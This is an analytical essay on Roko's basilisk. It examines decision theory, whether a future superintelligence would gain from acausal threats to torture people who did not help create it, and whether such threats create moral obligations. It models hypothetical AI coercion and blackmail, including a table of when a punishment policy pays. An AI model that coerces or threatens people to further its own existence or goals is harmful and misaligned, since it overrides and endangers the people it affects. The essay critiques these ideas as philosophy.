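# Free will, obligation and moral responsibility under threats from a future superintelligence

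## Roko's basilisk and the moral claims drawn from it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to create it. A user of the web forum LessWrong, writing under the name Roko, proposed it in July 2010. It is named after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because anyone who hears the argument is supposedly put at risk.

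According to LessWrong's own history of the affair, later discussion has focused more on how the forum's moderators behaved than on the merits of the argument. But the scenario also raises the moral questions of whether a threat can create an obligation, and whether a person is free enough to be blamed if an agent can predict what they will do. Someone is also presumably responsible for building such a machine, or perhaps for declining to build it.

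### What Roko wrote

Roko was writing for people who gave money to reduce existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On 22 July he posted about the strain on altruists who want to give everything to the cause and feel guilty about neglecting the people they love. On 23 July he added that if the effort succeeds and a benevolent superintelligence takes charge of the world, it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and did not give 100% of their disposable incomes to the cause. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to a course of action, in this case to make donors give more.

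The article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong, reconstructs why a benevolent agent would do such a thing. Some 150,000 people die every day, and a benevolent superintelligence could save many of them, so donors would do a great deal of good for each day they brought its arrival forward. That good might seem to justify the suffering of some donors. Roko had in mind an AI that acts on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", a term LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, used for a hypothetical procedure that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress.

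Roko wrote that the threat would fall on perhaps the less generous half of the people already working to reduce existential risk, while those who ignore the risk would enjoy a world of "fun and plenty". A donor who gives 40% of her spare income would fare worse than a neighbour who has never heard of the problem. Giving more out of fear might not help her either, since Roko thought that people who reason this way give the agent more cause to threaten them.

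The demand is also narrower than in most retellings, since Roko's agent wants money for reducing existential risk. In his circle, giving that money was nearly the same as helping to build the agent, because the Singularity Institute, where he was an intern, aimed to reduce the risk by creating a safe superintelligence before anyone created an unsafe one. Outside that circle, someone could meet the demand as worded without helping the agent at all, for example by spending all their spare money on watching for asteroids.

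Roko also suggested escaping the threat by buying a lottery ticket. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so the ticket wins in some branch. On this view, a donor who firmly commits to giving away the winnings has met the threat's terms for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was doing this himself, Roko answered "sure". This would be a poor way to meet a moral duty to reduce existential risk, since the cause gets nothing in nearly every branch. It makes more sense as a way to satisfy a threat, which is how Roko treated it.

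Roko called the punishment "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. He concluded that nobody should build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian about humanity's extrapolated values. In the comments, he proposed replacing the design with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers".

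Yudkowsky put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it at about zero, and he regarded torture and blackmail as contrary to ordinary human values. If he expected a design to behave that way, he said, "I would just build a different AI instead". Roko disagreed with him about what a benevolent agent would do, but agreed on rejecting a design that would punish people.

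Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the topic for several years, amid reports of distressed readers. The ban drew attention to the idea, and for a long time RationalWiki was the main source on it, although its editors had trouble following the reasoning and at first thought Roko was promoting the AI project he was criticising. According to LessWrong, users broadly rejected the argument, mainly because an agent that already exists seems to gain nothing by punishing anyone. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reports that some users took the idea quite seriously, but neither account gives figures.

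Popular versions often reverse the conclusion. In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), the wise course in the scenario is to help bring the AI into existence. In a stronger version, *FOTO Uznemirujući misaoni eksperiment oko AI-ja* from the Croatian news site 24sata, anyone who knows of the basilisk and does not devote the rest of their life to hastening its arrival is a traitor.

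Roko and those who retell his argument share the premise that such an agent, if it comes to exist, will punish those who knew and did not help. Roko found this consequence intolerable and so argued against creating the agent. The conclusion that people should help build it requires a further premise, that the agent will exist whatever anyone does. RationalWiki's summary includes this premise, describing the superintelligence as "hypothetical, but inevitable". While people can still choose what to build, the obvious response to a design that tortures its donors is not to build it. Only someone who has given up on that choice has reason to think first about appeasing the machine. Roko's own wording was conditional throughout, and he gave no argument that the agent was inevitable.

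The inverted version resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as if God exists because the possible loss from doing otherwise is infinite. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler describes how the scenario draws on older religious arguments. She treats the expectation of a superintelligence with a will of its own as implicit religion among people who define themselves against religion.

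### Predicting and being predicted

A future agent cannot change the past, so its threat can work only through prediction. An acausal threat is meant to work through the target's prediction of the threatener, with no message or physical influence passing between them. Acausal punishment is the harm that carries out such a threat after the conduct the threat was meant to influence is over.

Newcomb's problem is the standard model for choices of this kind. A being that predicts people almost perfectly sets two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The being has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. The contents are fixed before you choose, so your choice cannot change them, but it is strong evidence of what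 the opaque box holds.

Philosophers disagree about how to choose when someone else's conduct is correlated with yours but not caused by it. Causal decision theory is the view that you should choose the act with the best effects. An example from LessWrong is a game against an exact copy of yourself. If you both cooperate, you each get $10, and if you both defect, you each get $1. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Your choice has no effect on your copy's, and defecting earns you $5 more if the copy cooperates and $1 more if it defects. A causal decision theorist therefore defects, the copy does the same for the same reason, and each gets $1.

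Updateless decision theory, developed by the cryptographer Wei Dai, is the view that you should follow the policy that would have been best to adopt before you learned your situation. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to everything you might observe. You and your copy follow the same rule, so you will get either $10 each or $1 each, and the better rule is to cooperate.

The condition "before learning one's situation" matters most when the predictor has already examined the agent. The Retro Blackmail problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) is one such case. A researcher has stolen the original source code of a wealthy AI system and is considering attacking the system with a virus for ransom. The researcher will decide by predicting how a system running that code would respond. The AI system can rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides. A causal reasoner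 would see no point in this, because no later change can affect the stolen copy. A system that reasons about policies can recognize that an instance run from the stolen code will face the same question and reach the same answer. If it resolves never to pay, the researcher's prediction will therefore reflect that resolution.

The basilisk has the same structure, except that in LessWrong's version one party, Alice, lives earlier than the other, Bob. Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows exactly how Bob makes decisions, so his threat can influence her before he exists. If Bob is a causal decision theorist, he will not waste effort punishing a choice already made. Alice can foresee this, so she keeps her money. If he follows updateless decision theory, he might punish her, because punishing is part of the policy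 she foresaw, but there are serious doubts about whether he would and whether any human could understand his decision-making that well.

If Alice died a century before Bob appeared, it is not obvious whom he could hurt. In the scenario, he builds a simulation of her, watches whether it gives him the money, and torments it if it does not. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* argues that the threat is then meaningless to anyone who does not regard such a copy as herself, since she will never feel the torment. This seems a little too quick, because Alice might still care what happens to the copy, as she would care about a stranger who was going to suffer because of something she did. But then Bob is using the copy as a hostage, and her reason for paying him is concern for the copy rather than self-interest.

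Alice must predict what Bob, a mind far beyond her own, will do. If she can't, no threat has reached her and she has nothing to give in to. Bob must later reconstruct Alice from whatever traces are left after her death, which is impossible without reversing entropy, according to the RationalWiki article. If he gets her wrong, he punishes a stranger for choices that Alice may never have made. Even if he reconstructs her exactly, it is unclear whether a choice that someone can calculate so precisely was ever really hers.

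### Four different claims

People who draw a moral from the basilisk tend to run together four claims:

- Helping to create the future agent is in your interest.
- You are morally obliged to help.
- You would deserve punishment for not helping.
- People who build advanced AI, or who decline to build it, are responsible for what follows.

The claim about interest concerns prudential reasons, which are reasons that come from your own interests. Let *c* be how much you sacrifice by helping, *L* how bad the punishment would be, and *p* the amount by which helping lowers your chance of suffering it. On balance, self-interest favours helping when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Roko later spoke of "1/500 type numbers" for the probability of harm. If helping removed a danger of that size entirely, the punishment would have to be more than 500 times as bad as the sacrifice. Eternal torment would easily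 be that bad, and it would outweigh the sacrifice for almost any *p* above zero, which is why the argument resembles Pascal's wager. If the threat is empty, *p* is zero and you have no such reason to help.

This calculation concerns only self-interest, so it does not show that anyone has a duty to help the future agent. A moral obligation is a requirement that a person can justifiably be blamed for breaching without an excuse. Someone who finds a lost wallet with nobody watching is obliged to return it, even though they may have no selfish reason to do so. A mugging victim has a strong selfish reason to hand over her wallet, but she does the mugger no wrong if she escapes with it. An argument that people are obliged to help the future agent therefore needs a reason other than the harm it would do to them. The lives the agent might save could be such a reason, but if that reason is sound,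 it would be equally sound had the agent never threatened anybody.

A person is blameworthy when they are a fitting target of blame for what they did or failed to do. Someone can fail to meet an obligation without being blameworthy. For example, a woman who misses her friend's wedding because of a car crash has broken a promise but has a complete excuse. Desert is what a person merits because of their conduct, apart from any good that giving it to them would do. It comes in degrees, so a person can deserve a reproach without deserving anything like torture. Roko's agent punishes in order to give donors an incentive, but that incentive is a good that the punishment would do, so it doesn't make the punishment deserved. This fits Roko's remark about injustice, since he thought the threat might be real but did not think anyone deserved to be punished.

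24sata's version of Roko's basilisk blurs the distinction between prudence and blame. The article warns that merely knowing about the basilisk makes a reader vulnerable, guilty and damned. It gives no argument that being vulnerable makes the reader guilty, and learning that someone may hurt you isn't usually wrong.

The claim about responsibility would make sense even if no future agent threatened anyone. A donor who funds an AI that later tortures people has contributed to the torture, and Roko's case against the design relies on a similar idea. If she withholds the money, she might be responsible for deaths that a benevolent AI would have prevented. The same donation could count both for and against her, so calling her "responsible for what follows" tells us very little until someone specifies what follows and how much her contribution mattered.

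Obligation, blame and desert all seem to require some freedom. If Bob can derive Alice's refusal from facts about her brain and upbringing, one may doubt that it was up to her. Compatibilists hold that a person can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything she does, so Bob's success need not trouble them. Incompatibilists hold that determinism would rule out the freedom that responsibility requires. Alice's prudential reason is the same whichever view is right, since torture would be just as bad for her.

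## Whether a future agent has reason to carry out the threat

Alice, who is alive today, has something to fear from Bob, the future agent, only if he would punish her for not helping him. He has a motive to do so only if four conditions hold. Bob must come to exist. Alice must predict his policy accurately, because her prediction is the only link between what he does later and what she does now. Bob must be able to tell whether she predicted it, since punishing people who never had him in mind could not have influenced them. And his policy of punishing refusal must make help more likely.

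LessWrong's version of the story assumes the first two conditions, since Alice is certain that Bob will exist and knows his source code. No real person is in that position. All four conditions must hold together, so it isn't enough for each to be fairly likely. If each had a one in ten chance, given the ones before it, all four would hold one time in 10,000. That figure is only an illustration, and someone who fears eternal torment may still find a risk of one in 10,000 too high. The last condition differs from the others because it depends partly on how people respond to the threat.

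### Punishing after the fact

If Bob is a causal decision theorist, he won't bother to punish a choice that Alice has already made. People who make threats sometimes get round this problem by binding themselves in advance, but Bob can't, because he doesn't exist until after Alice has chosen. He also seems to have no reason to rewrite himself later into an agent that punishes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, examines causal reasoners that can rewrite themselves. If such a reasoner is about to play a game against its own copy, it will rewrite itself to cooperate, provided it can do so before the copying, because the rewriting then causes both copies to cooperate. After the copying it has no reason to, since nothing it does will affect the other copy. In general, it will change how it behaves in problems of this kind that begin after the rewriting, but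 go on doing badly in those that began earlier.

Soares and Fallenstein's result seems to apply to the basilisk, though they do not discuss it. Alice made her prediction before Bob existed. A superintelligence that starts out as a causal decision theorist would therefore not turn itself into a basilisk to get help from people alive today, however much it improved itself. Somebody would have to build it to reason differently from the start.

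Even a reasoner that takes its past commitments seriously may decline to carry out a threat. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier compares two farming stories. In one, I assure you that if you help with my harvest next week, I will help with yours a week later. Once you have helped me, returning the favour would take work and gain me nothing, and I am about to retire to Florida, where nobody will hold it against me if I don't help. Gauthier thinks it is still rational for me to help you, because I end up better off than if I had never given the assurance.

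In the other story, we share a lane, and I threaten to stop maintaining it unless you keep doing your part. If you stop anyway and I let the lane fall apart, I end up worse off than if I had never threatened you, because I would then have maintained the lane alone. Gauthier concludes that it is normally irrational to carry out a failed threat, and he came to think that this argument undermined his earlier defence of deterrence.

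Gauthier makes an exception for policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating against any competitor that cuts prices. Retaliating on a particular occasion may lose money, but it can still be rational if the firm is better off overall than it would have been without the policy. Gauthier had in mind human threateners, who exist when they adopt their policies. If his test carries over to Bob, Bob could not justify punishing Alice by her case alone, because the threat failed there. He would need a policy whose benefits outweighed its losses across everyone it covered.

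### When a policy of punishing pays

Updateless decision theory evaluates policies directly, so an updateless Bob would not dismiss the punishment just because Alice has already refused. He would still have to work out whether a policy of punishing people who refuse is worth having. Suppose, for illustration, that Bob gains 100 if one person helps him and loses 10 if he punishes one person, and that without any threat there is a 1% chance that Alice will help.

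If the policy raises the chance of help from 1% to 2%, Bob's expected gain is 1% of 100, or 1. He must also punish her in the 98% of cases where she refuses, for an expected loss of 9.8. If the policy raises the chance to 30%, he gains 29 and loses 7 from the punishments.

| Chance of help under the policy | Expected gain | Expected cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the threat changes nothing) | 0 | 9.9 | −9.9 |
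| 2% | 1 | 9.8 | −8.8 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 30% | 29 | 7 | +22 |

In general, let *a* be the chance of help without the policy and *b* the chance with it. If the agent gains *H* from help and loses *K* by punishing someone, the policy benefits it when (*b* − *a*) × *H* is greater than (1 − *b*) × *K*. With the numbers above, Bob benefits only if the threat makes people more than ten times as likely to help. An updateless agent that expected a weaker response would leave Alice alone, as a causal agent would.

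The common objection that torture would waste resources isn't very strong by itself, because a superintelligence might need few resources for it. If Bob lost 0.1 rather than 10 by punishing someone, he would gain overall once the chance of help rose from 1% to about 1.1%. Even if each punishment lost him 10, he could punish only one refuser in a hundred, chosen at random. If that frightened people just as much, a policy that raised the chance of help to 2% would gain him 1 and lose him about 0.1. But if a policy brings in no extra help, Bob loses overall however few resources the punishment takes.

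### Believing the threat

In a 2014 Reddit discussion, which LessWrong quotes, Yudkowsky gave two reasons to think that humans are not in Alice's position. One is that people know too little. Even two agents that both want to cooperate need strong knowledge of each other before either can count on the other to do its part. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried.

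His other reason is that Bob would much rather have Alice believe in the punishment than carry it out. Suppose that rumours about Bob are enough to raise the chance of help from 1% to 30%. He then has his gain of 29 whether or not he hurts anyone, and punishing refusers would leave him 7 worse off with no benefit. Punishing is worth it only if Alice would help a Bob who really punishes but not one who is bluffing, so she must be able to tell the two apart. The value of *b* therefore has to measure how people respond to Bob's actual policy rather than to rumours about it.

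People who still worry about the basilisk answer the point about knowledge by saying that Alice doesn't need to understand Bob's whole mind, only the few considerations that bear on whether he punishes, which fit into a short forum post. They are partly right, since a beginner who can't follow a chess grandmaster's calculations can still predict that she won't give away her queen for nothing. But one of those considerations is that bluffing takes fewer resources than punishing. To predict that Bob will punish, Alice needs a reason to think he won't bluff instead, and the short version of the argument doesn't contain one.

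They might add that Bob cannot bluff, because his reasoning and Alice's model of it are the same, so if he abandoned the threat, the Bob in her model would abandon it too. With an accurate model, Alice would then predict that he abandons it, and she could keep her money.

Another answer is that the threat works on humans, because some people stay frightened after reading all the rebuttals. But their fear doesn't help Bob unless it leads them to do more towards creating him than they would have done anyway, and they do it because they have correctly foreseen what he would do.

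### Refusing to comply

The first row of the table describes what happens if Alice has a refusal policy, a settled disposition not to comply with threats. The threat doesn't make her more likely to help, so Bob gains nothing by making it.

The Counterfactual Blackmail problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows why such a disposition can be valuable. A researcher can perfectly predict how a wealthy AI system will behave and is considering releasing a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The system can stop the virus by paying $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if the system will pay. A system that reasons causally will pay once the virus is out, because paying costs less than the damage, so the researcher releases it. A system that would refuse to pay avoids both costs, because the researcher never releases the virus.

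Some readers of Roko's argument worry that they learned about refusal too late, after they had understood the threat. Retro Blackmail, in which the system can resolve not to pay even after the researcher has stolen its code, suggests that it isn't too late. A causal reasoner would expect such a resolution to cost it $150 million instead of $100 million, so it might even pay $49 million to avoid being bound by one. But the researcher already takes the resolution into account when predicting whether the system will pay. Similarly, if Bob can reconstruct Alice well enough to know that she understood his threat on Monday, he can also know that she decided on Tuesday to ignore it.

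The theory behind this advice is unfinished. Choosing policies instead of individual acts is enough for an agent to refuse in Counterfactual Blackmail, but a causal reasoner that chose policies would still pay in Retro Blackmail. To refuse there, an agent has to treat its own decision and the decision the predictor derives from the stolen code as the same output of one procedure. Soares and Fallenstein say that nobody has yet satisfactorily formalised this.

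Some philosophers reject the advice itself. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz criticises functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and that a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would keep it quiet. He says you should of course pay. Someone who would refuse might have been less likely to face blackmail, but he argues that this doesn't help you now: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits he can't prove this to someone who disagrees.

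Parfit (2001) makes a similar point against Gauthier in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. You and I are on a desert island, and you want to enslave me by threatening to set off a bomb. I protect myself by becoming someone who ignores threats, and you can see that I have. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. Parfit thinks it was rational for me to acquire this disposition but would be irrational to act on it now, since I would die to keep a coconut.

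In both cases the victim knows that the threat is real. Alice has received no message from Bob. She can only guess what policy he will follow, and that policy would depend partly on how people like her respond. Her position looks more like that of someone deciding whether to become a refuser, and the critics have less to object to in that decision. Parfit allows that it can be rational to acquire the disposition to refuse, and Schwarz accepts that known refusers are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz also points out that refusing doesn't require an unusual decision theory, because a causal decision theorist who is proud or vengeful enough will prefer the damage to giving in.

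Alice's refusal might not deter Bob if he could make a commitment of his own. He might resolve to punish even firm refusers, hoping that Alice would foresee this and give in. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats are feasible, there is no obvious winner even when both sides predict each other perfectly. The target may deter the threat by refusing, or the threatener may commit first and the target may give in.

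The essay also reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because the better predictor can see the other's commitments and must adjust to them. That would favour Alice, since a superintelligence might know that she has resolved to refuse, while she can't check what it has resolved. Bob is also at a disadvantage because he can act only long after the conflict is over, which makes it hard to show that he means his threat. He can't, for instance, carry out a small part of it now as proof.

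### Pascal's mugging and rival agents

Someone might accept all of this and still want to comply because none of the objections is conclusive. They might argue that even a 0.1% chance that the basilisk is real makes giving in worthwhile if the torment is bad enough.

This is close to Pascal's mugging, a variant of Pascal's wager without infinite rewards and punishments. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which credits the idea to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of an AI that cares only about having as many paperclips as possible. Someone tells it that they control the universe and will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it hands over a few resources. A one in a trillion chance that this is true could be enough to make the AI comply. If the threat covered 10²⁰ paperclips, the expected loss would be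 100 million of them.

Your reasoning has gone wrong if a stranger can get whatever they like from you by naming a large enough number. Anyone who pays once has the same reason to pay every later stranger who tries it. Proposals for avoiding this result include limiting how much any outcome can count and treating a claim as less likely the more extravagant it is. Both have difficulties, but a person who would turn Pascal's mugger away needs some further reason to treat Roko's basilisk differently.

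The basilisk's threat depends on two things: that a superintelligence will exist, and that it will punish people for not having helped. One reason to take this threat more seriously than that of Pascal's mugger might be that it is less far-fetched, since humans would build the machine, perhaps within decades, whereas the mugger claims to run the universe. That makes it more likely that some superintelligence will exist, but it does much less to raise the probability of the punishment.

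Another weakness of the wager is that it considers only one god. A participant in the forum thread *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* makes the same objection to the basilisk, since it is easy to imagine many agents that might revive and punish you for failing to pursue different goals, and you can't know which to obey. A rival agent might punish everyone who helped Bob. With Bob alone, self-interest favoured helping when *p* × *L*, the drop in the risk of punishment times its badness, exceeded the sacrifice that helping required. If helping also raises the chance of an equally bad punishment from the rival by *r*, then (*p* − *r*) × *L* must exceed that sacrifice.

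When *p* and *r* are equal, the threats cancel out. But if *L* is enormous, even a slight difference between them could decide the matter, so it isn't enough to say that the opposite threat is also possible. Almost any agent with goals would probably want to exist, and so would want people to hasten its creation, but this is equally true of the rival and so doesn't show that *p* and *r* differ. Someone who speeds up AI research today also doesn't know which of the two agents will benefit. And wanting to exist is very different from being willing to torture people over it.

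Another reply is that rivals capable of acausal threats could also make acausal agreements, and so settle on a single demand. Even if they could, it is hard to see why they would do that rather than agree not to threaten anyone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion leaves the parties worse off in total, so agents that don't know whether they will make or receive threats have an interest in discouraging it. An updateless agent might even refuse to make a profitable threat if it thought its decision was correlated with those of agents that could threaten it.

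The thread containing the complaint about gods began with a post that tried to do without acausal threats. In the poster's scenario, you might already be living in a simulation full of people wondering whether to create simulations like it, and its maker punishes those who decide not to. The poster assumes that one person in 10,000 would think about this question in the ordinary world, and nearly everyone would in the simulation. Your thinking about it would then be about 10,000 times as likely if you were in the simulation.

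This doesn't show that you are probably in such a simulation. If the chance was initially one in a billion, it is now about one in 100,000. The poster concedes that the same reasoning would support any hypothesis in which the universe is full of people having exactly your thoughts. In the story, the simulations exist only because many people answered yes, so refusal matters here too.

### How readiness to comply feeds the threat

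In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky wrote that thinking about such blackmailers in enough detail is the only thing that gives them a motive to carry out the threat. The worked example differs slightly, in that Bob's motive depends on how much more help the policy brings him, which depends on how people are disposed to respond.

How much one person's disposition matters depends on how Bob chooses his targets. If he decides separately about each person, Alice's readiness to give in determines whether threatening her is worthwhile. If he has a single policy for everyone, her disposition has very little effect. Suppose a million people have understood the threat. On the figures above, 10,000 of them would have helped anyway, and Bob breaks even only if 100,000 help, so Alice's compliance adds just one person to the 90,000 more he needs.

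Under a single policy, people can also suffer for what others are disposed to do. If enough people comply, Bob has a reason to keep the policy, and Alice may be punished under it even though she would never have complied. He could save money by sparing firm refusers, but then everyone would have a reason to become one. So a person who gives in may slightly increase the danger to people who don't. This assumes that Bob's policy responds to people's actual dispositions. If he is only bluffing, a person's readiness to comply gives him no reason to hurt anyone, though it may still lead that person to help build a machine they fear.

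## Whether a threat can create a moral obligation

Suppose the doubts about the threat are all mistaken. Alice has predicted Bob correctly, he will exist, and he will torment her if she doesn't help him. She then has an excellent prudential reason to help, but whether refusing would be morally wrong is a separate question. Several philosophers have tried to derive duties from power or superior wisdom. Most of them never considered a case like Bob's, but their arguments might apply to him.

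### The gunman

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked how law differs from orders backed by threats. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a gunman who orders someone to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him if he doesn't. Hart argues that if the victim pays, we would say he was obliged to pay, but it would be wrong to say he had an obligation to pay.

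To say that someone was obliged to do something is mostly a statement about his beliefs and motives. He did it because he believed something bad would happen otherwise. Hart adds that the harm mustn't be trivial compared with the disadvantages of complying, so a threat to pinch the victim wouldn't count. Perhaps the victim must also have reasonable grounds for expecting the harm. If Bob's threat is as doubtful as it looks, Alice may not be obliged even in this weak sense.

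An obligation, unlike the pressure of a threat, does not depend on expecting punishment. A man with a duty to report for military service has that duty even if he is sure that nobody will ever catch him, and whether or not he reports.

Some legal theorists, including John Austin in the nineteenth century, defined an obligation as the likelihood of being punished for disobedience. This definition would support the basilisk argument, because Bob's intention to punish refusal would be enough to make refusal a breach of duty. But Hart points out that a man can have a duty to report for service even if he has bribed the police and the court and has no chance of being punished. On Austin's definition, that would be a contradiction. The definition also has the strange implication that Alice could end her obligation by burning her diaries, so that Bob had nothing from which to reconstruct her.

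Hart's more basic objection is that breaking a rule makes other people likely to react and also gives them a justification for reacting. A prediction that Bob will hurt Alice gives him no justification for doing so.

On Hart's account, obligations come from rules that people enforce with serious social pressure and believe necessary for social life or some prized part of it. A group that feared Bob could have a rule like that. It might require every member to give money and might shame anyone who didn't, and an observer could correctly report that giving was an obligation within the group. But the obligation would come from the group's rule, and Bob's threat would only explain why the group adopted it. An outsider or a doubtful member could still ask whether anyone was justified in blaming Alice for breaking the rule.

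### Promises made out of fear

In *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Thomas Hobbes holds that a promise made out of fear can bind. Where there is no government, someone who promises an enemy a ransom for his life owes the ransom. Even under a government, someone who has promised money to a thief must pay until the civil law releases him. Hobbes reasons that each side gets something from the bargain, and that people may lawfully promise out of fear anything they may lawfully do.

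Hobbes's theory of government depends on this conclusion, because he thought that people submit to governments out of fear, either of each other or of a conqueror. He argues in *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical* that if fear made agreements void, nobody would owe obedience to any government. So if Hobbes is right, Alice can't show that she has no obligation just by saying that she felt threatened.

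But Hobbes derives the duty from the promise, and Alice has promised Bob nothing. In his account, a conqueror gains a right to rule only when the people he has defeated agree to serve him in return for their lives, and he trusts them with their liberty. Hobbes says that captives kept in chains "have no obligation at all" and may justly escape or even kill their master.

Hobbes allows that silence or conduct can be a sign of agreement, so she could have signalled agreement without saying anything, but he also requires both sides to accept. He therefore rules out covenants with animals, because they don't understand our speech. He also rules out covenants with God, except through revelation or someone who speaks for God, because we couldn't otherwise know whether God had accepted. Bob doesn't exist yet, so a covenant with him would be at least as hard to make.

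Foreseeing what someone will do if you refuse is different from agreeing to his terms. A mugging victim who could read the mugger's mind would still have promised him nothing. This answers a defender of the basilisk who might reply that prediction takes the place of messages, so that Bob accepts the bargain when his later reasoning turns out as Alice foresaw. A private vow by Alice to serve Bob would not help the defender either. Hobbes says of vows to God that if the law of nature already commands the thing vowed, the obligation comes from that law rather than from the vow.

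Hobbes comes closest to deriving a right to rule from power when he discusses God. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he says that God's right to rule comes from "irresistible power", not from having created us. In his account, everyone by nature had a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. People gave up that right because nobody was strong enough to use it. Someone whom nobody could resist would have had no reason to give it up. A superintelligence might seem to be such a ruler.

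But Bob isn't irresistible when Alice has to choose. He threatens people because he needs their help, and they can withhold it. Also, Hobbes counts as God's subjects only those who believe that God governs the world and has given them laws, and God must have made those laws clearly known. Everyone else is an enemy. An enemy may suffer terribly, but that doesn't show that she has disobeyed anyone.

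Hobbes illustrates the point with the story of Job, a righteous man whom God allows to lose nearly everything. Job's friends infer from his suffering that he has sinned. God rejects the inference and justifies the suffering by his power alone. So even on Hobbes's view, which is so favourable to power, Bob's tormenting Alice would not be evidence that she had done wrong.

### Obeying an all-powerful god

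The standard objection to deriving duties from a powerful being's commands goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether pious acts are pious because they please the gods, or please the gods because they are pious. Geach (1969) sets out the modern version in *The Moral Law and the Law of God* before attacking it. If what God commands is not right, his commanding it gives us no moral reason to obey, though disobeying may be dangerous. If what he commands is right, it would have been right without the command.

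Geach agrees that some moral knowledge doesn't depend on God. We know lying is bad before we look at any revelation, and we can use this knowledge to test one, since a revelation from a god who might lie would be worthless. But he thinks we need God to see why we must never do evil so that good may come.

Geach calls it insane to then ask why one should obey God at all. He thinks the only rational answer to "Why shouldn't I?" appeals to something the questioner wants, and nobody can get what he wants by defying the being on whom everything depends. He compares such defiance to trying to cheat a man who holds the mortgage on your whole business and knows exactly what you are doing.

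Geach accepts that this is power-worship, but he restricts it to the supreme power. Earthly rulers can threaten us, but in his view any harm that reaches us comes from God. It made sense for Prometheus to defy Zeus, because Zeus hadn't made him and had only limited power over him. Bob is much more like Zeus than like God. He didn't make Alice, he wants her to help make him, and much of what she cares about doesn't depend on him.

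Geach's argument would show only that Alice would be mad to refuse, even if an agent capable of tormenting her forever is close enough to almighty for the argument to apply. Geach says he isn't calling obedience to God our supreme moral duty. A frightened person may not care whether refusing is mad or morally wrong, but the difference matters to whether Alice would be guilty. On that question the Euthyphro objection seems sound, because if funding Bob would be wrong, his demanding it does not make it right.

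Geach's test for revelations also counts against treating Bob as a moral guide, since he has a motive to bluff about the punishment.

### Deferring to a wiser agent

A better case for obedience might start from Bob's intelligence. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed his service conception of authority in the 1980s and defended a modified version in *The Problem of Authority*. He wanted to explain how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His main answer, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority's directives are legitimate when obeying them would help you follow the reasons you already have better than relying on your own judgement would. Raz thought the directives should be based on those reasons, and that they then replace your own weighing of the matter.

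Traffic rules are a simple example. Every driver has a reason to avoid collisions, but nobody can work out alone which side of the road to use. Once a legislator has picked a side, drivers do better by keeping to it than by judging for themselves.

Raz adds an independence condition, which requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for yourself. For example, you might end up with a better husband by obeying your mother, but still have good reason to choose for yourself.

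Applied to Bob, the argument would be that Alice already has reason to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and that a superintelligence would know far better than she does which projects will work. She would therefore do more good by following its instructions, and perhaps she has a duty to do so.

The threat adds nothing to this argument. Alice's reasons for reducing the risk don't include Bob's wish to exist. They don't include her fear of his punishment either, because a directive can't be based on a reason that exists only because its author will hurt people who disobey. The argument supports only taking expert advice about existential risk, and the expert might well advise her to build something other than Bob. If Bob wants all of her spare income, his demand affects how she lives her whole life, and the independence condition applies most strongly to demands like that.

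Alice also has no directive to follow, because Bob has told her nothing and she has to guess what he would say. A student who writes down what she thinks her teacher would answer is still relying on her own judgement. Alice would gain from Bob's wisdom only if she could predict his advice better than she could work out the right answer directly, and it is hard to see how she could.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that even good advice may carry no authority. If I would save more sensibly by doing whatever a financial expert told me, I would be foolish to ignore her, but it doesn't follow that I owe her obedience or that she could hold me to account for spending the money. Raz replied that he had never meant the normal justification thesis to be sufficient.

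Darwall had already set out the view behind this objection in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose you are standing on my foot. I might get you to move by making you see that I am in pain, and that pain is bad. Or I might demand that you move, as someone entitled to insist on it. If you ignore the demand, I can complain that you have wronged me. Darwall thinks moral obligation always involves this second kind of reason, which depends on somebody's authority to make a demand and hold others to it.

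A threat gives its target a reason to comply, but not the kind that creates a moral obligation. It makes refusing worse for the target without giving the threatener any standing to complain about a refusal. States also threaten people with punishment, but if a state is entitled to punish tax evaders, that is because it was already entitled to the tax. Bob would likewise have to be entitled to Alice's help before he threatened her, and nothing in the scenario entitles him to it.

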